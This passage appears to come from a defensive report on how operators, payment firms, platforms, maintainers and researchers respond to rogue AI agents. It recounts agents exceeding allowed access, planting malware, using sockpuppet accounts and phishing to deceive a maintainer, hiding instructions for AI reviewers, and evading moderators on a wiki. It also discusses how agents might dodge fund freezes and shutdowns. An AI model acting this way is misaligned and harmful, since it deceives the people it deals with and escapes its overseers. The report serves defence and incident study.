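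Blocking the wrong domain can help the attacker. The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 tried to reach a nonsense domain and stopped if it succeeded. The researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the domain on the day of the outbreak, which halted most of the spread. Organisations that blocked it as malicious left their machines exposed, since copies that couldn't reach it carried on encrypting. Network operators should therefore ask whoever has analysed the malware before blocking anything it contacts.

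Internet providers can also disconnect an entire hosting company, which matters most when the company ignores complaints. In November 2008 Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, sent providers evidence that McColo, a Californian hosting company, hosted the servers controlling several large spam botnets. Hurricane Electric, one of McColo's two internet providers, cut it off within an hour of looking into the evidence. The other provider did the same, and spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight.

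A few days after it was disconnected, McColo got back online for several hours through another provider's reseller, long enough for botnet operators to move some of their control systems to Russia. Within months, spam had returned to about its old level. The disconnection gave defenders time, which would have been most useful if someone had been ready to clean the infected machines.

Blocking by numerical address is cruder, because thousands of websites may share one address. In August 2022, Austrian providers blocked 11 Cloudflare addresses to comply with a court order against 14 copyright-infringing sites. Thousands of unrelated sites became unreachable in Austria for about two days.

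### Freezing funds

An agent that rents computers needs a way to pay for them. A card company can decline a payment in seconds, a bank can hold a transfer, and a cryptocurrency exchange can lock an account. Issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, can usually freeze tokens at any address. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it this way, and defenders have to wait until someone tries to sell it through an exchange that cooperates.

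The request normally comes from the victim or a tracing firm that follows the money on the public ledger. It lists the addresses or accounts and includes evidence of the theft. Staff at each company check the request, freeze any money still there, and pass on the addresses where the rest went.

On 21 February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Within roughly a day of Bybit's appeal for help, exchanges and issuers had frozen $42.9 million, or 2.9 percent. Two months later the frozen share was only 3.8 percent, and the thieves had converted most of the stolen funds to bitcoin. About three quarters of the freezing had therefore happened in roughly the first day.

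Ordinary bank transfers are much easier to stop than bitcoin payments. In 2023 the FBI asked banks to hold money in 3,008 fraud cases, and they held $538 million of the $758 million at stake, or 71 percent. The rate for all fraud would be lower, because these cases were reported early enough for a request to be worthwhile. Even so, an agent would be far more exposed if it relied on bank accounts instead of bitcoin.

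Stablecoin owners can also get advance warning of a freeze. Tether, the largest issuer, needs several people to approve a freeze, and the first approval appears on the public ledger before the freeze takes effect. The tracing firm AMLBot reported in 2025 that owners had moved more than $78 million in the time between the two. A person might miss the warning, but an AI agent could watch the ledger constantly and move its funds within seconds.

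A freeze prevents future spending but doesn't switch off a server the agent has already paid for. It can also hurt people who received the money innocently, such as a shop that sold something to the thief. Freezing an address that belongs to an exchange might lock the funds of thousands of customers. A hold that expires after a day or two unless someone produces better evidence would limit the damage and still cover the hours when freezing works best.

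### Shutting down the internet

If an AI system had spread to machines worldwide, blocking one host or account at a time might be too slow. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. The paper assumes that the system threatens humanity or the continuity of the US government.

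One option is to explode nuclear weapons in or near space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse. Data-centre buildings might shield the machines inside, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack. Another option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work but calls them highly speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

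Shutting down the internet is the option that would depend most on private operators. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| Method | Who would have to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop announcing the routes that tell networks where to send data | Nearly all of the "Tier 1" companies, whose networks form the internet's backbone | Many are outside the United States, automatic systems might reverse the change, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks |
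| Switch off the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses | 12 organisations, nine of them with US headquarters | Saved records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points, where networks meet, and undersea cables | Operators of more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 existing or planned cables | Satellites and private links would remain, and the work would need thousands of people |

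Vermeer suggests that the root servers may be the easier target. Three of the 12 operators are US government bodies, and the rest are companies, universities and non-profit organisations, including one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But people need domain names much more than software does. An AI system that had saved the addresses of its copies could keep communicating while human responders lost their email and websites.

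Vermeer estimates that disconnecting only the 10 to 20 busiest internet exchange points and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. This would slow an AI that had to move large model files between continents, but it would be less useful against copies that only needed to exchange short messages.

Two accidents give some idea of what would happen. On 30 August 2020 a faulty filtering rule disabled much of the network of CenturyLink, a Tier 1 company, for about five hours. Cloudflare measured a drop of only around 3.5 percent in global traffic, which supports Vermeer's point that the internet routes around damage well. On 4 October 2021 Facebook accidentally withdrew its own routes. Its services were down for about six hours, partly because the mistake also disabled the tools its engineers needed, so they had to go to the data centres in person.

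A deliberate global shutdown would put every responder in the position of those engineers. Vermeer writes that financial systems, traffic control, public safety, military functions and the control of critical infrastructure all rely on the internet. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet to coordinate them. This is Vermeer's most convincing objection, because it applies even if every operator cooperates and the shutdown succeeds.

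Vermeer mostly asks whether the US government could take control of the operators, and says little about whether they would agree to help. Agreement is the only realistic way to get foreign operators' help, and their engineers would want a reason to trust the request. Vermeer concludes that coordination before a crisis could allow local and regional measures that are less destructive than a global one. Operators already know how to carry out one such measure, cutting off a single uncooperative host, as the providers did with McColo.

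### A joint protocol: the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

Online platforms already have a standing arrangement for acting together within hours, though it was not designed for AI emergencies. On 15 March 2019, a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours, while users spread others on competing sites. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies had founded in 2017, then created a protocol for such events.

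The protocol relies on hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. A company that finds a terrorist video adds its hash to a shared database, and other members can check uploads against it. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. Each company reviews matches under its own rules instead of removing them automatically, which is also safer under competition law.

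GIFCT replaced its original Content Incident Protocol in 2025. *The Incident Response Framework* describes the three kinds of alert that GIFCT members now use. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers material that attackers made themselves, and a Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers who were very active online but did not film the attack. An Incident Advisory covers events where the facts are still unclear.

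GIFCT members exchange information as soon as they hear of an attack. According to GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*, a Perpetrator Content Incident then requires a formal decision by the Operating Board, which consists of member companies. Staff alert all members and the government concerned, and members start adding hashes. GIFCT ends the incident when attempts to upload new versions have died down, and holds a debriefing afterwards.

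The times and item counts below come from three GIFCT documents: *Incident Response* (2022), a debriefing on the Buffalo attack; a statement on San Diego (2026); and *Incident Response* (2026), on Schongau.

| Attack | Activated (US Eastern time) | Open for | Distinct items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, United States | 14 May 2022, 4:52 p.m. | 25 h 39 min | About 870 |
| San Diego, United States | 19 May 2026, 11:18 a.m. | 45 h 39 min | About 110 |
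| Schongau, Germany | 8 July 2026, 3:22 p.m. | 23 h 6 min | About 4 |

GIFCT doesn't publish the most important figure, which is how long after an attack it acts. In Buffalo, the activation came nearly two and a half hours after the gunman opened fire at about 2:30 p.m. Twitch, which carried his broadcast, had ended it within two minutes of the first shots. GIFCT's list of incidents gives 18 May for San Diego. If the attack happened that day, the formal decision didn't come until the next day.

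The Buffalo video spread anyway. A copy on Streamable, a video site outside GIFCT, drew more than three million views before the site removed it, and people shared links to it on larger platforms. GIFCT admitted in its debriefing that it had planned to share hashes of web links and of attackers' manifestos but had neither ready. It also said it was a small organisation with limited capacity.

GIFCT had grown to 39 member platforms by the end of 2025, with GitHub and Anthropic joining that year. X, a founding member when it was Twitter, has left. GIFCT's workload is growing faster than its membership. It activated its framework 14 times in 2025 and at least 24 times in 2026 by 21 October, counting the three latest cases in its *News & Updates*.

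The most persistent criticism is about accountability. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that such arrangements let a few large companies set the limits of speech for everyone, while outsiders can't check what is in the shared database. A wrong entry can also spread one company's mistake to the others. By the end of 2025, members had given feedback on only about 2 percent of hashes, though they mostly agreed with the entries. Human Rights Watch has warned that fast removal destroys evidence of war crimes, and investigators of an AI emergency would have the same reason to want platforms to keep removed material.

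In response to some of this, GIFCT now holds debriefings with governments and civil society after each Perpetrator Content Incident. The 2025 revision followed a review by GIFCT and an extremism research centre, in which participants worried about AI-generated material appearing around attacks.

A version for AI emergencies could use the same contact list and much the same sequence, but members would have to share different information. An agent can rewrite its tools and open new accounts, which makes it harder to recognise than a cropped copy of a video. Members would need to exchange server addresses, payment addresses and details of suspicious accounts, and update them every hour or so. Some of that is personal data, which GIFCT keeps out of its database, so the companies' lawyers would have to agree on rules beforehand.

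Waiting for a board of company representatives to approve an alert would also be hard to justify when an agent can act every few seconds. Since an alert doesn't oblige any member to remove anything, a duty officer could issue it alone and the board could review the decision the next day. A false alarm would only take up some staff time at each company, unless members had set their systems to automatically block whatever the alert listed.

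## Open-source maintainers: refusing, reverting and patching code

A registry can take down a malicious package, but repairing a flawed one falls to its maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a piece of open-source software. Anyone can read such software, reuse it and propose changes to it. Companies build it into their own products, so a single change can end up on millions of machines whose owners have never heard of the project. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, 60 percent of the maintainers surveyed said they weren't paid for the work.

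A maintainer who rejects a malicious change protects every machine that would have installed it. If the maintainer accepts the change, or loses control of an account as the axios maintainer did in March, the attack reaches those machines under a trusted name.

### What maintainers can do

The easiest step for a maintainer is to refuse a proposed change. Contributors usually propose changes on a code host such as GitHub, and the maintainer either merges each one into the project or closes it. Closing takes one click and needs no justification. An honest contributor loses only some time, because they can propose the change again.

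If a bad change is already in the code, a maintainer can revert it. The project's version history keeps every earlier state of the code, so this usually takes minutes, unless later changes depend on the bad one. But a revert only fixes the project's own copy. If the change has gone out in a release, the maintainer also has to withdraw that release. On PyPI, for example, a maintainer can "yank" a version, and installers then skip it unless a program's requirements specify exactly that version. Yanking doesn't remove the copies people have already installed and are still running.

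Patching code in an emergency takes longer than refusing or reverting it. Maintainers have to reproduce the problem, write a fix that doesn't break other things, and adapt it to each version they still support. They don't control the later steps, in which distributors, such as the makers of Linux systems, repackage the fix and the owner of each machine installs it.

Maintainers have no legal right to tamper with other people's machines. In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, a JavaScript package, added code that overwrote files on computers that seemed to be in Russia or Belarus. A maintainer who tried to disable a rogue agent with code hidden in an update would face much the same legal risk as someone who hacked back, and would make people less willing to install the next urgent fix.

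### The student who warned myNetwork

In late July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malware into myNetwork, an open-source project on GitHub. The agent was attempting a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had given it open internet access and switched off the developer's misuse filters. The agent wrongly concluded that infecting myNetwork would help it finish the exercise. Its proposed change looked like a fix for a crash but contained a dropper, a small program that installs malware.

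Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the dropper and warned on the project's page that nobody should merge the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how the agent, using the account that had submitted the change, argued with him, altered the code to hide the evidence, and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. The agent then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the change and to think it would be helpful. Willison reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the agent plans to post the second account's comment a few minutes after the first account's denial, so that the two would look independent.

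Demir didn't realise that he was arguing with an AI agent, and began to doubt his conclusion that the code was malicious. He ran the code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of his computer, and used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. He found that he had been right, and the project's developer confirmed this and closed the change.

Demir took good precautions. He gave the warning before he was certain, and a false alarm would only have delayed a bug fix. He also kept the code away from his own files. According to AISI's diagram, the agent briefly had access to the sandbox of a suspicious outsider who tested the code, presumably Demir. On an everyday computer, the agent might have found his passwords.

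AISI's *Incident Report* credits a human maintainer with catching the code. SC Media reports that Demir raised the alarm, so it is unclear whether the project's own review would have caught the code. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

AISI discovered the problem separately on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so the people on GitHub had to deal with it by themselves for up to three days.

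AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, included at least one such action. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says it can't yet tell how likely this behaviour is outside such tests.

GitHub had already suspended one account after an agent used it to create malicious repositories, and the agent appealed. After AISI notified GitHub, it helped remove what the agents had left behind and alert the users they had contacted. No single maintainer could have done that, because a maintainer sees only their own project.

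Closing the change might not have ended the attack, because the agent also emailed the developer and another person under invented names. Some of the emails carried malware meant to steal GitHub credentials so that the agent could merge the change itself. Maintainers who refuse a malicious change should distrust unexpected messages that arrive around the same time, and require more than a password to merge code.

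### The agent that wore down a Fedora maintainer

Two months earlier, another agent did get a faulty change accepted. On 27 May Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux system Fedora, wrote to the project's mailing lists about an AI agent that seemed to be working through a contributor's account. It had assigned dozens of bug reports to that account and closed others without fixing anything. It had also sent the faulty change to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. When people objected, it replied with one justification after another until the maintainer gave in and merged it.

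The first suspicious activity dated from 7 April, seven weeks earlier. The contributor told Williamson that someone had stolen the account's credentials. Williamson could not tell whether this was true, or even whether the contributor had written the new emails, because they didn't read like the old ones and the GitHub account they gave as genuine was an hour old. He could clean up without knowing, so he went through the account's activity in the bug tracker for the whole year, corrected each affected report and followed the links to changes in other projects.

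*AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, adds that some other projects had accepted the agent's changes and that Fedora revoked the account's group privileges. According to the blog post *an ai agent submitted code to fedora* (2026), Anaconda's developers reverted the faulty fix in a release on 2 June, six days after Williamson's message. Williamson had found nothing that looked outright malicious, though six days would be a slow response to malware.

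An Anaconda developer pointed out that preparations for a real attack could look very similar, with an eager newcomer making harmless changes and slowly earning trust. Someone spent more than two years becoming a co-maintainer of xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, then hid a backdoor in two of its releases in 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating slow logins, before most systems had installed either release.

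### PHP2Shell

Roughly 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in.

The main accounts of the emergency are the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) and Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). The other dates below come from Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), which collects statements by Amazon and others; Rijo's *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (2026); and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

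| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer finds the first signs of one flaw |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the cause, Calif with a way to exploit it |
| 17 October | An attacker tries the exploit on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | News of the flaws leaks |
| 21 October, 13:30 | PHP releases the fixes, a day earlier than planned |
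| 25 October | Researchers find traces of a campaign that has taken over 25 servers |
| 28 October, 05:14 | GreyNoise records the first successful attack on its decoys |

The longest delay came before anyone knew how to exploit the flaws. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, says the security team had several possible fixes in 2024, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or forcing changes to many add-ons. The team needed consensus to choose one and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure", and the team is moving to majority decisions.

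AI-assisted research then showed how serious the problem was. Calif was auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026). Wiz reported the same cause on 24 August. Three organisations had found the flaw within two weeks, so it was reasonable to assume that an attacker with similar tools could find it too. Fixing it became the top priority. Several people worked on it full time, and eventually around the clock, but it still took ten weeks.

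The maintainers had planned a coordinated disclosure for 22 October and had given distributors the patch in advance. On 20 October, a forum user posted that an announcement was coming. The user later said they hadn't known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. Early on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard released its copy of the fix. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

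PHP moved its release forward by a day but could not release the fix sooner because it was still packaging it. For about 22 hours, site owners knew of the danger but had no official fix. People shared settings that might reduce the risk, but a PHP core developer replied that the only mitigation was to update. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Greig counts hundreds of websites that went offline, and the US National Security Agency urged owners to disconnect systems they hadn't patched.

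Irei asks whether this was a real emergency or "mass hysteria". GreyNoise's decoy servers had recorded 209,276 attempts to exploit the flaws from 414 addresses by 28 October, but the company could confirm only two successes, both from the same address. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity set up a decoy to be easy to exploit and captured 35 successful break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. One explanation for the small number of confirmed attacks is that the exploit depends on hitting the same part of a server repeatedly, which is difficult on a busy site.

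The most serious known damage came from an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take over 25 servers, some in a network affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls in four countries from what seems to be the same campaign. Firewalls are easy to miss in an emergency about websites because their owners may not know the devices run PHP.

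In hindsight, shutting down was probably more than most sites needed. Sites going offline don't fully explain the low success rate, since the decoys stayed exposed throughout. But on 20 October very few people knew how hard the exploit would be to use, and a working one did exist. Krazit also notes how quickly modern AI models can produce exploits for new flaws. Shutting down was a reasonable precaution for an organisation that could close for a day without much harm, such as a news site, which loses some readers and can reopen at once. A hospital or a payment service would have needed a stronger reason.

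The October fix was also incomplete. In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from PHP2Shell (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Anyone who had updated in October had to update again.

### How quickly users install a fix

Suppose that, once a fix is out, half of the remaining vulnerable installations update every five days. The share still exposed after *t* days is then 0.5^(t/5), which is about 66 percent after three days.

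Even this assumes that everyone eventually updates. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch, partly because PHP no longer supports the versions they run. The last column of the table shows what happens if half never update and the rest update at the same pace as before.

| Days after the fix | Still exposed if everyone updates | Still exposed if half never do |
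|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 94% |
| 3 | 66% | 83% |
| 5 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 25% | 63% |
| 30 | 2% | 51% |

To leave only 10 percent of installations exposed after three days, half of those remaining would have to update every 22 hours. Individual owners are unlikely to manage that, but hosting companies can update many sites at once. DreamHost, for example, applied the PHP fixes across its whole network. If hosts that already have the patch cover 40 percent of installations on release, the share exposed after three days falls from 66 to 40 percent. Without those hosts, reaching 40 percent would take nearly a week. This is the main argument for giving distributors the patch early. The risk is that one of them releases it too soon, as Chainguard did, but this seems worth accepting if the list of recipients is short and limited to companies that update machines for many others.

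Clear instructions also save time. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent 21 October working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Linux distributors often add a fix to an older version without changing its number. According to sonic0002's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a fully patched Ubuntu server still reported version 8.3.6, while PHP's own fixed release in that series was 8.3.36. An owner who checked only the number would have thought the update had failed.

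The notices also differed in urgency. The Foundation called it "imperative that you update now", while PHP's release notice for version 8.4.27 announced a security release and said users "are encouraged to upgrade". A banner at the top of the page carried the urgent warning, but anyone who received only the text of the notice could have taken it for routine maintenance. An emergency notice should open with the danger and the deadline, then give a command that checks for the fix itself.

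### Fatigue, thin review and AI reviewers

The Fedora agent won its argument by outlasting the maintainer. An agent can write a plausible reply to every objection at any hour, while a volunteer has to read each reply after work. Checking whether a contributor is human won't reliably solve this, since Demir and the Anaconda team both took agents for people. Limits that apply to everyone are safer. A maintainer could close any change that still has unanswered objections after two rounds of discussion, and lock the thread. GitHub also lets a project temporarily restrict comments to people who have contributed before. Some honest newcomers will find these limits unfriendly, which is a drawback for projects that depend on recruiting them.

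Maintainers should give no weight to endorsements from strangers, because an agent can create as many as it wants. A rule that two established maintainers must approve each change would have made the fake reviewer at myNetwork useless. Many projects have only one maintainer and can't follow this rule, but they could ask a maintainer of a related project to review any change that touches installation, passwords or network connections, since malware usually needs at least one of these.

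AI has also increased the number of reports that maintainers have to read. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports, about one a day, that were invalid, duplicated others or couldn't be reproduced. Maintainers can't safely ignore reports from AI-assisted research, because one of them revealed PHP2Shell.

AI review helps with some of this. PHP's team uses it to test reports and group those with the same cause, though a person makes every decision and works on every patch. Claude helped Demir confirm that he was right when two accounts told him he was wrong. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and would be most useful to the projects with the fewest people.

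But an agent can also attack an AI reviewer. The agent at AISI hid instructions for AI coding tools in a bug report on another of the developer's projects, and left a fake automated message to persuade the next AI agent that the change was already approved. An AI reviewer that read those messages and had permission to merge code could have merged the agent's code. An attacker can also test its code on the model the reviewer uses, and rewrite it until the model finds nothing wrong.

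For these reasons, an AI reviewer should see the proposed code but not the discussion around it, and should hold no credentials. It should be able to block a change but never approve one. Then, if someone deceives the AI, the project is no worse off than it would be without an AI reviewer, as long as the maintainers don't skip their own review whenever the AI raises no objection. Many will be tempted to skip it when they have little time and a long queue.

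## Security researchers: finding, tracing and disclosing

Security researchers can compare activity across many sites and projects, and may discover that the same AI agents caused several odd events. Some researchers work for security firms or non-profits, and others are volunteers. Few can stop an agent themselves, so they have to get their findings to someone who can.

The work usually follows the same order. Someone notices unusual activity, such as hundreds of new accounts on a site that hardly anyone uses. They copy the pages, the edit history and any public server logs in case the site's owner or the agents delete the originals, and record when they made each copy. They extract traces from the copies, which are names, phrases or web addresses so unusual that an unrelated site would rarely contain them. They search for those traces elsewhere, work out who can stop the activity, notify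 that party and then publish.

### A German wiki as a message board

DseWiki is a German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit, but it had few editors by 2026. That May, AI agents from OpenAI began using it as a message board. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) describe about 18,000 posts in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They concluded that OpenAI had given the agents research questions and meant them to read the web without writing on it, a limit the agents got around. The agents shared their answers, so an agent could reply almost at once if another had already answered its question.

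Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 names. The number of agents may differ, because an agent could sign each post with a different name. According to TechSpot, the researchers' published dataset is smaller, with 14,666 edits under 3,103 names.

Most of these dates come from Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

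| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on another public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and clears them as spam |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and create backup pages |
| 22 June | Activity stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents post one last burst, on a different topic |
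| Late August | Researchers find the posts |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |

The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June an agent warned the others about this and gave them the name of a backup page beginning with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. Locking the whole wiki against edits would probably have worked better. It would have kept the evidence in place and only slightly inconvenienced the site's few human users, though the agents might have moved elsewhere.

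The report came 103 days after the first post on DseWiki, although a person had noticed something wrong after only nine. Treating the posts as spam was reasonable, since old wikis attract a lot of it. But about half of the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, and an email to the company in early June might have stopped the agents before their busiest week.

After that, nobody outside OpenAI was looking. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report by Seetharaman and Satter of 4 September, cites insiders who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and her colleagues began searching only after the Hugging Face attack became public in late July, by which time the agents had been silent for weeks.

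The researchers started with no particular site in mind and asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website an agent in such a test might be able to write to. Its answer included early wikis. When they asked for examples, it listed the software that DseWiki runs on second among the wikis. They then checked the candidates with a script. Anyone with a reason to try could have done this in May.

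### Following the traces to other sites

Within a few hours of the report, an independent German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, was posting links to other sites the agents had used. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat service Discord. By the following week the group had linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high-school chemistry wiki. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not trace most of the sites to any company.

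Geo News' *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, compares six sets of investigators who searched for sites the agents had used. Many matched text from DseWiki to identical text posted elsewhere at about the same time. Others matched usernames, or looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. One researcher counted at least 10 sites, another 18, and Von Arx's group 23. Reuters could not verify every site, but all the investigators it spoke to put the total above 10.

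A large search can turn up matching text by chance. If an unrelated page has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a particular trace, a search of ten million pages would produce about 100 false matches. Requiring a second trace that is equally rare and independent of the first would cut the expected number to 0.001. Real traces are seldom independent, because people copy text from page to page, but a matching phrase, username and date together are much stronger evidence than two matching phrases from one post.

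The wiki data also helped explain an attack that had puzzled security firms since May. Agents had uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped new sign-ups for four days, and the uploads ended on 13 May. Many of the packages fetched documents from British local government websites, which seemed pointless because the documents were public.

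Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, followed a lead from Wiedermann-Möller and attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and a detection tool classified the ones they tested as entirely AI-written. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the resemblance to the wiki agents' work more convincing, since agents with research questions to answer would have a reason to collect public documents. The names had been visible since May, but only the second case made them meaningful. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reports that OpenAI was still investigating the claim on 15 September.

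RubyGems had contained the attack four months before anyone named a culprit, so attribution is not always urgent. Here it mattered more for finding other victims than for stopping the attack. On 23 September the research group Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), based on the public records of a service that scans suspicious web addresses. The paper traces similar activity back to 6 March and describes attempts to hack three data providers, including an Australian government health site. Cable and colleagues marked which findings they were less sure of, such as possible activity in November 2025.

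They saw no sign that the hacking attempts had worked, but warned that their records were incomplete. The same day, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Public traces can therefore make an incident look smaller than it was. Owners of sites named in such a report should check their own logs.

### How sure the attribution was

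Von Arx and colleagues worked only from public traces, unlike the METR and Redwood Research staff who had investigated the July attack from inside OpenAI. No single trace was conclusive.

| Evidence from DseWiki | Who else could have produced it |
|---|---|
| Names such as "OpenAIResearcher" | Anyone, since users choose their own names |
| Traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud | Any Azure customer |
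| Page requests made through ChatGPT | Anyone using ChatGPT |
| Visits from OpenAI's own internet addresses | Hardly anyone outside OpenAI, but its staff might have been looking into someone else's agents |

An impostor could have faked the first three, though it is hard to see why anyone would have posted thousands of times about construction wages and cancer rates to do so. The visits made OpenAI the most likely source, and the company confirmed after publication that the agents were its own.

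It is less certain when OpenAI found out, and the company has not given a date. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, so the researchers inferred that staff had shut the agents down. Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode. Visits before 22 June would suggest that the company ended the activity, while later visits would show only that it eventually learned of it. Employees may have visited both before and after that date.

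Some accounts of the case also contain mistakes. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the incident to May 2023, three years too early. Ars Technica describes the exercise as probably a test of hacking ability, but Clark (2026) quotes the researchers in *Import AI 472* as saying that the agents were looking things up on the web. Investigators should check the saved posts before relying on a summary, especially for dates, because a wrong date can make two related events look unconnected.

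A false accusation would be more serious if the attacker had planned it. In 2018, malware that disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code meant to make North Korean hackers look responsible, and Western governments later blamed Russia. An AI agent could easily leave another company's name in thousands of places. An early report should therefore describe the activity and the traces it left, and say "agents calling themselves OpenAI's" until there is evidence of their origin that would be hard to fake.

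### Coordinated disclosure when an attack is under way

Coordinated disclosure gives a software maker time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it. Researchers usually set a deadline so the maker can't delay the fix indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days.

If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero gives the vendor seven days to fix it before making it public. Secrecy protects users only from attackers who don't know about the flaw, so it helps less once attacks have begun. Users may be able to protect themselves before a fix exists, such as by switching off the affected feature. A sensible first notice gives these steps without explaining how the attack works.

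An agent's tools may reveal a flaw that nobody has reported. The agents that attacked RubyGems in May tried to steal users' API keys (credentials for programs) through a flaw unknown at the time. Someone else found the flaw independently, and RubyGems announced a fix on 22 July. Nobody knows whether the agents' attempt succeeded. A researcher who had analysed the agents' packages in May might have found the flaw ten weeks sooner, so such tools are worth studying even after an attack seems to be over.

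When the problem is a running agent, its developer may be the one to notify. The developer's deadline should be set in hours, because it can stop an agent without writing and testing a patch. But the developer may already know about the problem and prefer to say nothing, and it holds most of the evidence. OpenAI asked to see the wiki report before publication, and both Reuters and the researchers refused.

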